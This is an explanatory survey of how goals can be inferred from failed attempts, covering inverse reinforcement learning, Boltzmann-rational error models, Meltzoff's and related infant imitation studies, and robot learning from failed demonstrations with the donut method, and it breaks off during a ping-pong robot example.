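# Inferring intended goals from failed attempts, and what this offers for superhuman tasks

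## What it means to infer a goal from a failed attempt

Inferring a goal from a failed attempt means working out what someone was trying to do from behaviour that did not achieve it. People do this all the time. If a man with both hands full of magazines bumps into the doors of a closed cabinet, anyone watching can tell that he wants to put the magazines inside. Researchers have tried to give robots and learning algorithms the same ability, partly because people may want AI systems to do tasks that no person can do. For such tasks, the only human attempts to learn from are failed ones.

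The cabinet scene comes from an experiment with 18-month-old children. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, the psychologists Warneken and Tomasello (2006) had an adult act it out, and the children tended to open the doors for him. They did so significantly less often in a control condition, where he bumped into the same doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. The bump was much the same in both conditions, but he was trying to put the magazines in a different place, and the closed doors were in his way only in the first. Across all the tasks, 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child or said anything.

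A person's goal is easier to infer from some failures than from others. Three young chimpanzees in the same study helped reliably when a human was reaching for an object, but not when the human faced an obstacle or got the wrong result. Warneken and Tomasello guess that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to recognize. *The Development of Altruistic Behavior*, a later review by Warneken (2013), describes the skill of inferring a goal as detecting the discrepancy between what a person wanted and what happened.

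An observer of the cabinet scene also knows that cabinets hold things, that doors open, and that a man with full hands can't open them. The last fact explains why the man fails. Without it, his walking into the door would look like evidence that he wanted to. Most of the technical difficulty lies in explaining the failure.

### Goals, rewards and policies

A goal is the outcome an agent (a person, a robot, a program) is trying to bring about, whether or not it succeeds. To compute with goals, researchers usually write them as a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a short rule for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. For the magazines, the rule could subtract a small amount for every step until they are in the cabinet. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's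 action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that gets a lot of reward. A demonstration is a record of an agent doing a task or trying to.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they defined the problem for "observed, optimal behavior". A failed attempt is usually not optimal, so their version of the problem does not cover it.

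*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) divides the field into behavioural cloning, which reproduces what the demonstrator did, and IRL, which infers the objective behind it. Cloning can work well when the demonstrations are good, but a robot that cloned the man with the magazines would walk into cabinets. With a reward function, the robot can compute its own policy, including one that nobody has shown it.

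The same property helps when circumstances change. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a cost function for foot placement from demonstrations. Because the costs depended on features of the terrain, the robot could plan its steps on ground it had not seen. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Most of those travellers presumably reached their destinations. When attempts fail, there is more reason to infer the goal, but it is also harder to infer.

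### Bayes' rule for goals

Several goals can usually explain the same behaviour, so it makes sense to ask how probable each one is. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal given the observed behaviour. P(goal), the prior, is how plausible the goal was beforehand. For example, people put magazines into cabinets more often than they hit cabinets on purpose. P(behaviour | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer calculates the product for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the rule to whole reward functions, arguing that a typical problem contains too little information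 to yield a single answer.

Failed attempts cause trouble in the middle term, the likelihood. Suppose an observer assumes that people pursue their goals perfectly. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the magazines inside would put them down, open the doors and pick them up again, so the probability of walking into the doors, given that goal, is zero. Multiplying zero by any prior gives zero, so the observer rules out the goal that is obvious to everyone in the room. Failures caused by bad luck don't create this problem, since even a perfect golfer misses some putts. But wherever the agent did something that a perfect agent would not have done, the likelihood needs an error model, which is an assumption about how behaviour departs from the best pursuit of the goal.

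Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated B less likely, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. When the dot then turned towards B, they quickly revised their ratings.

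The researchers compared several models of these judgments. One model could explain a detour only as noise. Another let the agent change its goal on the way, and a third let it run an errand first. The changing-goal model fitted this experiment best. This is decent evidence that people do something like Bayesian inference over goals, at least when they watch dots move through mazes. It also shows that the inferred goal depends heavily on which explanations for a detour a model allows, since the same detour could suggest different goals depending on whether it is read as a mistake, a change of mind or an errand.

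### The Boltzmann-rational model

The most common error model makes better actions exponentially more likely than worse ones, and treats mistakes as random. An agent that behaves like this is Boltzmann-rational. In a situation s, it picks action a with probability

P(a | s, goal) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward, judged by the goal in question, that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows towards infinity it becomes certain to take the best action. Ramachandran and Amir write α for β, and economists divide by a noise scale σ, so β = 1/σ.

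In an invented example of the formula, a visitor steps out of an office into a corridor, with the lift ten paces to her left and the stairs ten paces to her right. Each pace counts as one unit of effort. If she wants the lift, setting off to the left takes 10 units in all, and setting off to the right takes 12, because she has to walk the wrong pace back. If she wants the stairs, the two figures swap. She takes one pace left. At β = 1 that pace has a probability of 0.88 if she wants the lift and 0.12 if she wants the stairs, so with equal priors the odds favour the lift by about 7 to 1. At β = 3 they favour it by about 400 to 1. At β = 0 the pace carries no information about which she wants.

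Now suppose she wanted the stairs. If the first pace was a slip, she turns round, and her next pace to the right exactly cancels its evidence. If she misremembers the building and thinks the stairs are on the left, she keeps walking left. After five paces, at β = 1, the odds in favour of the lift are about 22,000 to 1, and each pace has made the wrong answer more certain. The Boltzmann model works with scattered errors but can go badly wrong when the errors are all in the same direction.

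A known limitation of a fixed β is that it treats departures from the reward as uniform noise and leaves out systematic bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes this, though it still calls the Boltzmann assumption the standard model of human decision-making. Systematic bias is common. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) lists planning biases, attitudes to risk, wrong beliefs about how the world responds, and exaggerating for a pupil's benefit. Other error models can represent some of these. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes producing short-sightedness by changing how heavily the simulated person discounts the future, or optimism by changing what the person expects actions to lead to.

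The Boltzmann model is still used partly because it is convenient and partly because several lines of reasoning lead to it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two: it is the distribution that assumes the least while matching certain facts about the observed behaviour, and it describes an agent that has to spend effort to find out which option is best. The first idea also underlies maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Economists derive the same formula differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. In their models the person always chooses the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer can't see everything that went into it. The two accounts therefore explain a failed attempt differently, either as a slip by the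 visitor or as a choice to go left for a reason that nobody else knew about.

Researchers also have to choose β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that estimating β requires a calibration task whose reward the researchers already know. If they have to guess, a low guess is safer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In its simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. This matters a lot for failed attempts, which tend to contain many suboptimal choices. If the error model is unrestricted, provably no amount of behaviour is enough to determine the goal.

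### Three things called failure

The research literature uses "failed" and "suboptimal" for runs that carry quite different information.

In some failed attempts, the person wanted an outcome and missed it, so the behaviour still points towards the goal, but with some error. Several misses can bracket the goal. If some throws land long and others short, for example, the target is probably in between. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes a method by Grollman and Billard for learning from people who tried a task and could not do it. Someone has to label the runs as failures and sort them by hand into those that overshot and those that undershot.

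Other runs are bad on purpose, as when a driving instructor parks across two bays to show a learner what not to do. She did what she meant to do, so an observer who applies Bayes' rule naively will conclude that she likes to park that way. An observer who knows her purpose can rule out that outcome, but learns little about which of the remaining outcomes is the right one. Toddlers are sensitive to a related difference. Warneken and Tomasello's infants handed back objects that an adult had dropped by accident, but tended not to when he had thrown them down deliberately, although the object ended up on the floor either way. An algorithm that receives only the label "failed" can't tell deliberate failures from accidental ones. If it avoids everything with that label, it may also avoid near misses, and so the region around the goal.

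Some runs reach the goal inefficiently, as when the traveller arrives by a poor route. The outcome is then good evidence about the goal, but it is less clear how much to infer from the route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows what can be learned from such runs without a Boltzmann model. The method needs an upper bound ε on how far each demonstrator fell short of the best possible performance. It computes each demonstrator's shortfall under every candidate reward function and discards any candidate for which a shortfall exceeds ε. The remaining candidates form the feasible set.

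Each new demonstrator either shrinks that set or leaves it unchanged. She will shrink it if she spends enough time in situations that the others never visited and her bound is tight enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrators can identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. The bound ε must be loose enough to keep the true reward but tight enough to exclude many others. The method never excludes a flat reward, under which everything is equally good, so the researchers need a further rule for choosing among the rewards that remain.

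This approach works better for inefficient attempts than for attempts that fail outright. If reward comes only on reaching the goal, a miss by a centimetre and a miss by a kilometre both score zero, and a bound loose enough to allow either miss will allow almost any goal. To learn more from a near miss, researchers need a measure of closeness, and choosing one already requires some knowledge of the goal.

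### Tasks that no person can complete

A superhuman task is one that no available person can complete. For some of these tasks, people can still check the result. Nobody can find the prime factors of a sufficiently large number by hand, but anyone with a calculator can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. Likewise, no human can play chess as well as the best programs, but anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. Rawat and Rust note that programs surpassed the best human players by playing against themselves, with a known reward for winning. The programs did not have to infer the goal from anyone's behaviour.

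For other superhuman tasks, people cannot check the result. Suppose an AI system proposes a fifty-year plan for a country's water supply that is better than any engineer could devise. Nobody can confirm that by reading the plan. Its results would take decades to appear, and even then nobody could compare them with what another plan would have achieved in the same country.

The value of failed human attempts depends on whether people can check the results. If they can, they can usually state the goal too, and their failures mostly give hints about method. When people cannot check results, their attempts may be one of the few records of what they want. But it is then also unclear which attempts failed and by how much, so it is hard to test a model of people's errors against them. That model would have to come from easier tasks, and it might not carry over to harder ones.

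Three questions help in comparing the cases that researchers have studied. The first is where the information about the goal came from (the failed behaviour, or labels, instructions and prior knowledge that someone added). The second is who or what recognised success. The third is what the observer, or the designer of the algorithm, assumed about errors. For the man at the cabinet, the information came from his movement and from what the children knew about cabinets, and the experimenters had decided beforehand which act would count as helping. Nobody had to write down what the children assumed about his errors, but the designer of a robot has to write down the assumptions it will use.

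## Toddlers who complete an act an adult failed to do

When an action succeeds, its outcome matches its goal, so a researcher can't tell which one an observer is responding to. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of how dogs react to people's intentions, explains that researchers use failed actions partly to get around this problem. The most famous such experiment is in Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995). His subjects were 18 months old, too young to explain what they thought an adult was doing, so he let them watch an adult try and fail to do something with objects, gave them the objects, and recorded what they did.

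### Three misses, then the child's turn

Forty children took part, each on a parent's lap across a table from the experimenter. Meltzoff's laboratory had built five objects that the children could not have seen before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard enough. Another was a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pushed with a stick. The other three were a nylon loop that fitted over a prong, a string of beads that went into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole in it that fitted over a short dowel.

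Meltzoff divided the children into four groups of ten. One group saw the adult complete each act three times. A second group saw him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He gave no sign of failure in his words or his face. A third group watched him handle the objects for just as long without attempting the acts (he pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards, for example), and a fourth group saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each object.

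Children who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.00 of the five acts, which was not significantly different from the 3.80 completed by those who had seen the acts done properly. The two control groups averaged 1.00 after irrelevant handling and 1.20 after no demonstration. The difference between the demonstration and control groups was present from the first object, with which eight of the ten children in each demonstration group completed the act, against five of the 20 controls.

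The children could have copied the adult's misses, which would have been easier than fitting the square over the dowel. Meltzoff searched the videotapes for children reaching the goal by trial and error and found none. Sometimes a child's hands slipped off the dumbbell, exactly as the adult's had, but the child immediately pulled harder and stopped only when the dumbbell came apart. The children also weren't continuing a pattern in the adult's movements. The adult had missed the dowel to the left, to the right and above, so continuing the pattern would have meant missing below.

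In a second experiment, Meltzoff used only the dumbbell, with 60 more children. Half of them saw a person try to pull it apart and slip. The other half saw a mechanical device make similar movements, with pincers that gripped the two ends, pulled outwards and slid off. Both groups watched closely and neither seemed frightened. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the group that had watched the machine. Meltzoff concluded that the movements alone did not suggest the outcome, and that 18-month-olds interpret people's behaviour in terms of goals. He left open whether they also think of an intention in the person's mind, which they would not need to do to infer a goal.

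### Whether the objects supply the goal

A loop and a prong look as if they belong together, so a child might work out what to do with them without considering what anyone wanted. Psychologists call the uses an object offers its affordances. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, pointed out that Meltzoff's failed attempts displayed the affordances much better than his control did. In the failed attempts, the beads touched the rim of the cylinder each time before they fell, whereas in the control they dropped to the table without touching it.

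Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with replicas of the objects and two new conditions. In one, infants saw the objects in their starting state for ten seconds. The experimenter then put up a screen, did the act behind it, and revealed the finished state for another ten seconds. The infants saw the loop on the table and then on the prong, but never saw anyone move it. With the box, they only heard the buzzer. In the other condition, the experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and put them back. He did this only once per object, because repeating it might have looked like a series of failed attempts. The dumbbell started in one piece, so he held it still.

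The first experiment tested 40 infants aged about 19 months, and the second tested 40 aged about 17 months, again with ten in each group. The table shows the share of trials in which infants performed the target act, with Meltzoff's figures for comparison.

| What the infants had seen | 1995, within 20 s | 2002, first experiment, within 20 s | 2002, first experiment, first action | 2002, second experiment, within 20 s | 2002, second experiment, first action |
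|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed acts | 76% | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and end states | – | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | – | 48% | 28% |
| Irrelevant handling | 20% | 25% | 12% | – | – |

Over the full 20 seconds, infants who had seen the failed attempts did not do significantly better than infants in either new condition. Those in the new conditions could evidently find the target act without seeing anyone try and fail to do it.

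The columns for first actions come from a change in the scoring. Meltzoff counted a target act whenever it occurred in the 20 seconds. Huang and colleagues noticed that infants often did several things with an object in that time. They reasoned that a child who has learned an act by watching should do it first, and that a child who does it second or third may have discovered it by playing. On this measure, infants who had seen the completed acts scored much higher than every other group, and the failed-attempt group was no longer significantly better than the group that had watched irrelevant handling. In the first experiment, 58% of the failed-attempt group's first actions were neither the target act nor a copy of the adult's failed attempt, which doesn't fit well with Meltzoff's impression that children went straight to the goal.

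Huang and colleagues also argued that if infants reproduce what adults intend, they should have copied the adult who slid the loop along the top of the board, since he presumably meant to do so and succeeded. Such copies made up only 6% of first actions in that group. The children in Meltzoff's study copied pointless acts much more readily, averaging 2.6 out of five. The difference in scoring may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

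The critique is a good one, but it rests largely on a lack of significant differences between groups, and groups of ten can easily miss a real difference. In the first experiment, for example, the infants who saw start and end states did not differ significantly from the handling control either, whereas the failed-attempt group did. In the second, the overall effect of condition within 20 seconds fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). The new conditions may also have revealed the goal. The finished state shows it outright, and most adults who saw someone holding beads over a cylinder would assume that the beads were about to go in. Children could therefore arrive at the target act in several ways, and the results don't settle which one they used after a failed attempt. Huang and colleagues argued that Meltzoff's procedure had not ruled out simpler explanations, but they did not deny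 that infants read intentions in everyday life.

The machine is harder for them to explain. Its pincers made much the same slipping motion on the same dumbbell, yet few children pulled it apart. But children may learn less from a machine for reasons that have little to do with goals. Flatebø, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, reviewed 29 studies of children under three and found that they often understood robots better when the robots responded to them, which Meltzoff's device did not do. Similarly, *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation* reports that 18- and 24-month-olds did not often complete failed acts they had watched a person perform on video. The children who did better also tended to share more of their attention with the experimenter during the video. Some of the gap between 60% and 10% may therefore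 reflect a lack of social contact.

### Helping as a stricter test

As in the cabinet task, the other controls in Warneken and Tomasello's helping study changed the adult's purpose and kept the objects the same. In one task, a spoon fell through a hole in a box and the adult tried to grasp it through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side. The infants retrieved it for him through the flap. They did so significantly less often when he had thrown the spoon into the box on purpose. The flap was just as easy to open in both cases, so the box's affordances can't explain the difference.

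The infants also did something for the adult that he didn't know how to do. They could see what he wanted and knew a better way to get it.

Infants helped more in the experimental condition than in the control condition in six of the ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 infants helped at least once. The other four tasks are difficult to interpret, since an infant who understands the goal may still not know how to help, or may not feel like helping.

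### Younger infants and later studies

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, repeated Meltzoff's procedure with two age groups. The 18-month-olds completed the failed acts in 72% of trials, according to Huang and colleagues, but the 12-month-olds seldom did. Infants of both ages reproduced fewer acts when they saw only the result than when they saw the whole action. Those who saw only the result had not seen how the objects looked beforehand, so this difference may not count against the affordance explanation. When Huang and colleagues also showed infants the starting state, they got a stronger effect.

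A 12-month-old who fails this test may still understand goals, because the child also has to imagine a result that never happened and then produce it, as Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) point out in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*. In their own experiment, infants saw the result. An adult made a toy dog jump into a house through the chimney, with the door either locked or open. The door was open for all the infants when their turn came. Of those who had seen the adult use the chimney despite the open door, 13 of 16 used it too, compared with 7 of 16 who had seen her use it when the door was locked. The difference appeared mainly on the second trial, so the evidence is not overwhelming, but it suggests that one-year-olds can already take account of what prevented a person from doing the obvious thing.

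Nielsen (2009), in *12‐Month‐Olds Produce Others' Intended but Unfulfilled Acts*, then tested 44 infants aged 12 months with new objects, designed so that young infants could readily identify the likely outcome. This time, the infants who saw failed attempts produced the intended outcomes as often as those who saw completed acts. The result gives some support to both sides, because the infants responded to the failed attempts, but whether they could do so depended on how clearly the objects suggested an outcome.

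The basic finding at 18 months has held up fairly well. In *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children*, Ellis, Lewington and colleagues (2020) gave 86 children aged 14 to 34 months several tests, including a failed-attempt test and a helping test. The pass rates on both agreed with earlier research, and helping was one of the easier tests. However, they describe control trials only for the helping test, so their results can't show whether children in the failed-attempt test inferred the adult's goal or responded to the object's affordances. Small studies of toddlers also call for some caution. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds with the materials of a widely cited experiment on false beliefs and found no evidence of the anticipation that the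 test relies on. That experiment measured where children looked, so the failure to replicate it doesn't apply directly to studies in which they pull a dumbbell apart.

### What the children already knew

The positions of the misses give only limited evidence of what the adult was aiming at. In an invented example, the stick lands 2 cm to the left of the button, then 2 cm to the right, then 2 cm above it, and the observer expects misses to scatter around the target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm in each direction. The three misses are then about 4.5 times as probable if the adult was aiming at the button as they are if he was aiming at the spot where the first one landed. But they are about 1.2 times as probable again if he was aiming at a blank patch about 7 mm above the button, at the average position of the misses. Only the observer's prior favours the button over that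 patch, since people seldom press blank patches.

Meltzoff also made the inference easier by staging the failures. The adult only pretended to try, and his misses usually fell at equal distances around the target. If all three had landed 2 cm to the left, as they might with someone who misjudged the angle, the same calculation would favour the blank spot on the left over the button by a factor of 4.5. A child who knows about buttons might still choose correctly despite the misleading movements.

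Toddlers need to know the plausible outcomes, and being able to perform the act seems to matter too. *Infant action understanding* reports that infants who had practised using a cane as a tool later imitated the goal of an experimenter's tool use. Without that practice, their success depended on the skill they had already developed on their own. The trained infants did not pay more attention to the goal, so the practice had apparently changed what they understood. Toddlers need not be able to perform the act in the same way as the adult. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, a paper on robots that infer human goals, describes children who faced a barbell too large for their hands. Some gripped one end between their knees and pulled the other with both hands.

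Those children could tell when they had succeeded, because the barbell came apart. The children in Meltzoff's study also heard the buzzer or saw the beads drop into the cylinder. If a child's first guess about the adult's goal was wrong, the child could try again within seconds. People who watch failed attempts at a superhuman task can't test their guess about the goal by finishing the act themselves.

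## Robots taught by people who could not do the task

People who want a robot to do a task they can't do themselves usually hire an expert to teach it, or practise until they can demonstrate the task successfully. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, note that experimenters often do one or the other for difficult tasks such as unicycle riding, and seldom report what this required. They looked for a way to teach the robot with the user's failed attempts instead. Grollman asks, "isn't the real goal to make robots that can do things we can't?" in *When robots learn from our mistakes* (2011), an announcement of the work by their university, EPFL.

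The idea came partly from Meltzoff's experiment. His toddlers apparently worked out what result the adult wanted, and they could tell when they had produced it, but Grollman and Billard's robot could do neither.

### What the failures are assumed to show

The method in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) relies on the explicit assumptions that the person is attempting the task and tries to correct his failures. A driving instructor who parks badly on purpose, for example, violates both.

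The robot should search near the failed attempts, since they reflect what the person thinks a success would look like, but it should not repeat them, since they are known not to work. Any part of the movement that is the same in all the attempts is probably right. Where the attempts vary, they are probably all wrong, so the robot should search more widely there, and their spread suggests which values are worth trying.

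The last rule assumes that mistakes show up as disagreement between attempts. This suits a person who has misjudged how hard to throw and keeps adjusting, but if he lets go of the ball too late every time, his attempts all agree on the late release and the robot will copy it. The robot experiments compared only two failed attempts, so some of the agreement may also have been coincidence.

### The donut distribution

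At every moment, the robot's controller reads a joint's position and sets its velocity. The researchers fit a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves) to the positions and velocities in the demonstrations. For any position, the mixture gives a distribution over the velocities that people used there. If the demonstrations had been successful, the robot could use the average velocity, on the assumption that people's errors cancel out, but the average of several failures may be another failure.

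Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, examined two methods that deliberately avoid repeating the person's mistakes. The donut method, which they developed further, doesn't require anyone to sort the failures into overshoots and undershoots. It replaces each bell curve over velocities with the difference between two bell curves that have the same centre:

D(v) = 2 × W(v) − N(v)

W is a wide bell curve and N is a narrow one. The general formula multiplies W by γ and subtracts N multiplied by γ − 1. The researchers set γ to 2, so D = 2W − N. The area under each curve is one, so the area under D is 2 − 1 = 1, as a probability distribution requires. If N is half as wide as W, it is also twice as tall, and the subtraction leaves exactly zero at the centre. Further out, N falls away faster than W, which leaves a hump on each side. In two dimensions the humps join into a ring, which explains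 the name "donut", also a pun on "do not".

A number ε between 0 and 1 controls how deep the hole is:

ε = 1 − 1 / (1 + V)

V is the variance of the demonstrated velocities at that position. Where the attempts agree exactly, V and ε are both 0, the curve has a single peak at the average, and the robot copies the person. As the attempts diverge, ε approaches 1, the probability at the average falls towards zero, and the humps move outwards. The researchers also choose how far out the humps can go, which in one of their illustrations is three standard deviations of the original bell curve.

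The robot then uses the most probable velocity. No formula gives the highest point of several donuts added together, so the robot climbs from its previous velocity to the nearest peak, which keeps the motion smooth. The starting point for each run is random. If a run fails, the robot adds it to the data, refits the curves and tries again.

### Two tasks with one joint

Grollman and Billard tested the method on two tasks that each used one joint of a robot arm. In the first, a square foam block lay with one side over the edge of a table, and the robot had to knock it from below so that it stood on end. The block had to leave the robot's hand to stand up, but it toppled over if it had too much momentum. In the second, the robot had to hit a small catapult so that a ball landed in a basket on the opposite wall. Lab members demonstrated the tasks by moving the robot's arm by hand, and each training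 set contained two failures.

Using only the failed demonstrations, the robot needed an average of 4.2 trials to stand the block up (over ten training sets) and 6.7 trials to get the ball into the basket (over three). The researchers argue that random exploration would be unlikely to succeed because both tasks need an accurate velocity at particular moments.

They also compared the method with PoWER, an algorithm that averages the settings of earlier trials, gives more weight to those with higher rewards, and adds random noise. PoWER needs a reward for each trial, so the researchers wrote a reward function for each task. The basket reward depended on how far above or below the rim the ball hit the wall. The block reward depended on how close the block came to upright or, if it toppled, how fast it was turning as it passed upright. They also used these rewards in a version of the donut method.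 The table shows the average number of trials to the first success, with standard deviations where they reported them.

| Learner | Standing the block up | Launching the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, no reward | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, with reward | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 7.67 ± 0.58 |
| PoWER, with reward | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 11.00 ± 5.29 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.11 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

The donut method was more consistent than PoWER. Grollman and Billard attribute this to the way it concentrates on the parts of the movement where the person was unsure. They concede that the two methods' averages may not differ significantly, and PoWER normally starts from a successful demonstration. The donut method also did no better with the reward than without it. People learned to launch the ball in about half as many trials as the robot, so a person who failed twice at this task was close to succeeding.

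Another laboratory got mixed results. Michieletto, Rizzi and Menegatti, in *Robot learning by observing humans activities and modeling failures*, used recordings of actors throwing a ball. All the actors had thrown correctly, but when a small humanoid robot copied 34 of their throws, only 11 went into its basket. The donut method produced 15 new throws using just the 23 that missed, and 11 of them scored. When it used all 34, only four out of 15 scored. It would be strange if adding successful examples made the method so much worse, so luck probably had a lot to do with both results.

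### More settings to choose

The donut method had problems when more than one joint had to move. Even with two, the robot soon reached positions that nobody had demonstrated, where the fitted curves gave little information about what a person would do. Two donuts close together could also fill in each other's holes, which made the robot more likely to repeat a known failure.

Grollman and Billard therefore stopped modelling velocities and described each attempt by a few settings that fixed the whole run. They fitted one broad bell curve G to the failed attempts and cut a hole in it at each of them. They called the result a multi-donut:

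P(x) ∝ G(x) × Π [1 − exp(−dₖ² / 2)]

The symbol Π means that the brackets for all the failures are multiplied together. In each bracket, dₖ is the distance from x to failure k, measured in hole widths. The bracket is 0 at the failure itself, 0.39 one width away and 0.86 two widths away. Since no bracket is greater than one, a hole can only lower the probability, even inside a neighbouring hole. To choose its next attempt, the robot draws a point at random from G and keeps it with a probability equal to the product of the brackets. Otherwise it draws again.

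Six people supplied attempts at two kinds of task. In a simulated game of mini-golf, they set the speed and angle of a shot and sometimes the ball's position, which brought the number of settings to four. In a more abstract task, they searched for a single correct point, with colours as feedback. Some versions of the golf game took people fewer than ten attempts, while the abstract task with four settings took more than 50.

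The researchers compared several ways of using the failures. One fitted a bell curve to all the attempts, and others added holes of various widths. The simplest method, which centred the bell curve on the person's last failed attempt without any holes, did best overall. The table gives the average number of trials a simulated robot needed in one of the harder tests, where only a single point counted as success. Each row uses one person's failures.

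| Person | No holes | Holes of equal width | Holes of varying width | Centred on last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3,356 | 6,547 | 4,331 | 335 |
| G | 13,000 | 274,418 | 176,828 | 64,756 |
| M | 1,061 | 759 | 597 | 420 |
| K | 446 | 135 | 187 | 51 |
| J | 60 | 59 | 56 | 198 |
| D | 147 | 80 | 83 | 45 |

Grollman and Billard picked these as examples of bad results. In tests where many settings led to success, all the methods did about equally well.

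Ruling out settings that failed is not much use here because each failure eliminates so little. If four settings can each take ten noticeably different values, there are 10,000 combinations, and 30 failures eliminate 0.3% of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning from Failure* that when a robot learns from its own mistakes, a failed run does not show which other action would have worked. To get past this, their robots also used successful runs, along with models trained on videos of people to predict the results of alternative actions. They averaged 81% success on seven tasks, compared with 40% for robots that only copied the demonstrations.

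A person's last attempt can be informative because they have watched the earlier ones fail and adjusted. Grollman and Billard concluded that people do improve over attempts, and that they are good guides because they get richer feedback than the robot and have a better sense of how things move. But the experiment favoured this conclusion, because participants continued until they succeeded and the researchers then removed the success from the data. The last failure was always the attempt just before a success. If nobody completes the task, there is much less reason to think the last attempt was close.

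### Averages, trends and the direction of a miss

Even when people improve, the best way to use their attempts depends on how they miss. Suppose a ball has to leave a robot's hand at 3.0 metres per second, and a person has tried 2.0, then 2.4, then 2.7. The average is 2.37, which is further from the correct speed than two of the three attempts. A straight line fitted to the attempts predicts 3.07 for the next one, which is nearly right. Now suppose the correct speed is 2.8, and the person has tried 2.0 and then 3.6. The average is exactly right, but the straight line predicts 5.2, and the last attempt is as far off as the first.

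A single donut does badly in both cases. With the limit of three standard deviations from the illustration above, ε is only 0.08 in the first case because the attempts are similar. The robot treats them as nearly right and tries a speed of about 2.3 or 2.4. In the second case, ε is 0.39 and the robot tries about 2.2 or 3.4, since the donut's central dip is at 2.8. A multi-donut would do better in the second case because its holes are at 2.0 and 3.6, which leaves 2.8 as the most probable speed.

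The speeds alone don't show which case the robot is in. Knowing whether each throw went too far or fell short would help, and some later work added this kind of information. Nemec, Vuga and Ude (2013), in *Efficient sensorimotor learning from multiple demonstrations*, taught a robot to flip a matchbox upright from two failed demonstrations, one where the box fell back and one where it went right over. They defined an error that was negative if the box fell back and positive if it flipped over, so the sign of the error after each trial determined which demonstration the robot should move towards. The robot learned the task in four trials in simulation and five on real hardware. In a further simulation the box fell back in both demonstrations, and the robot still found the right movement by going beyond them. In all these experiments, the researchers had to build the goal of an upright box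 into the formula for the error.

Langsfeld, Kaipa and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Imitation Learning of Dynamic Manipulation Tasks*, recorded people pouring liquid into a moving container and had a robot learn trends in how they changed their movements between failing and succeeding. This can work only if some of the people succeed, and 93 of the 170 recorded attempts were successful.

### A ping-pong robot that wore out

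Rai, de Chambrier and Billard tested the multi-donut on a real humanoid robot in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*. The robot hit a catapult with one arm to launch a ping-pong ball, then tried to hit the ball with a racket in its other hand. Thirteen people controlled it with a joypad, usually for about 20 trials each, and hit the ball in 53 of 266 trials, or about 20%. The racket arm was in almost the same position in every success, so the researchers fixed it there and had the algorithm search for the launch speed and the delay before the stroke.

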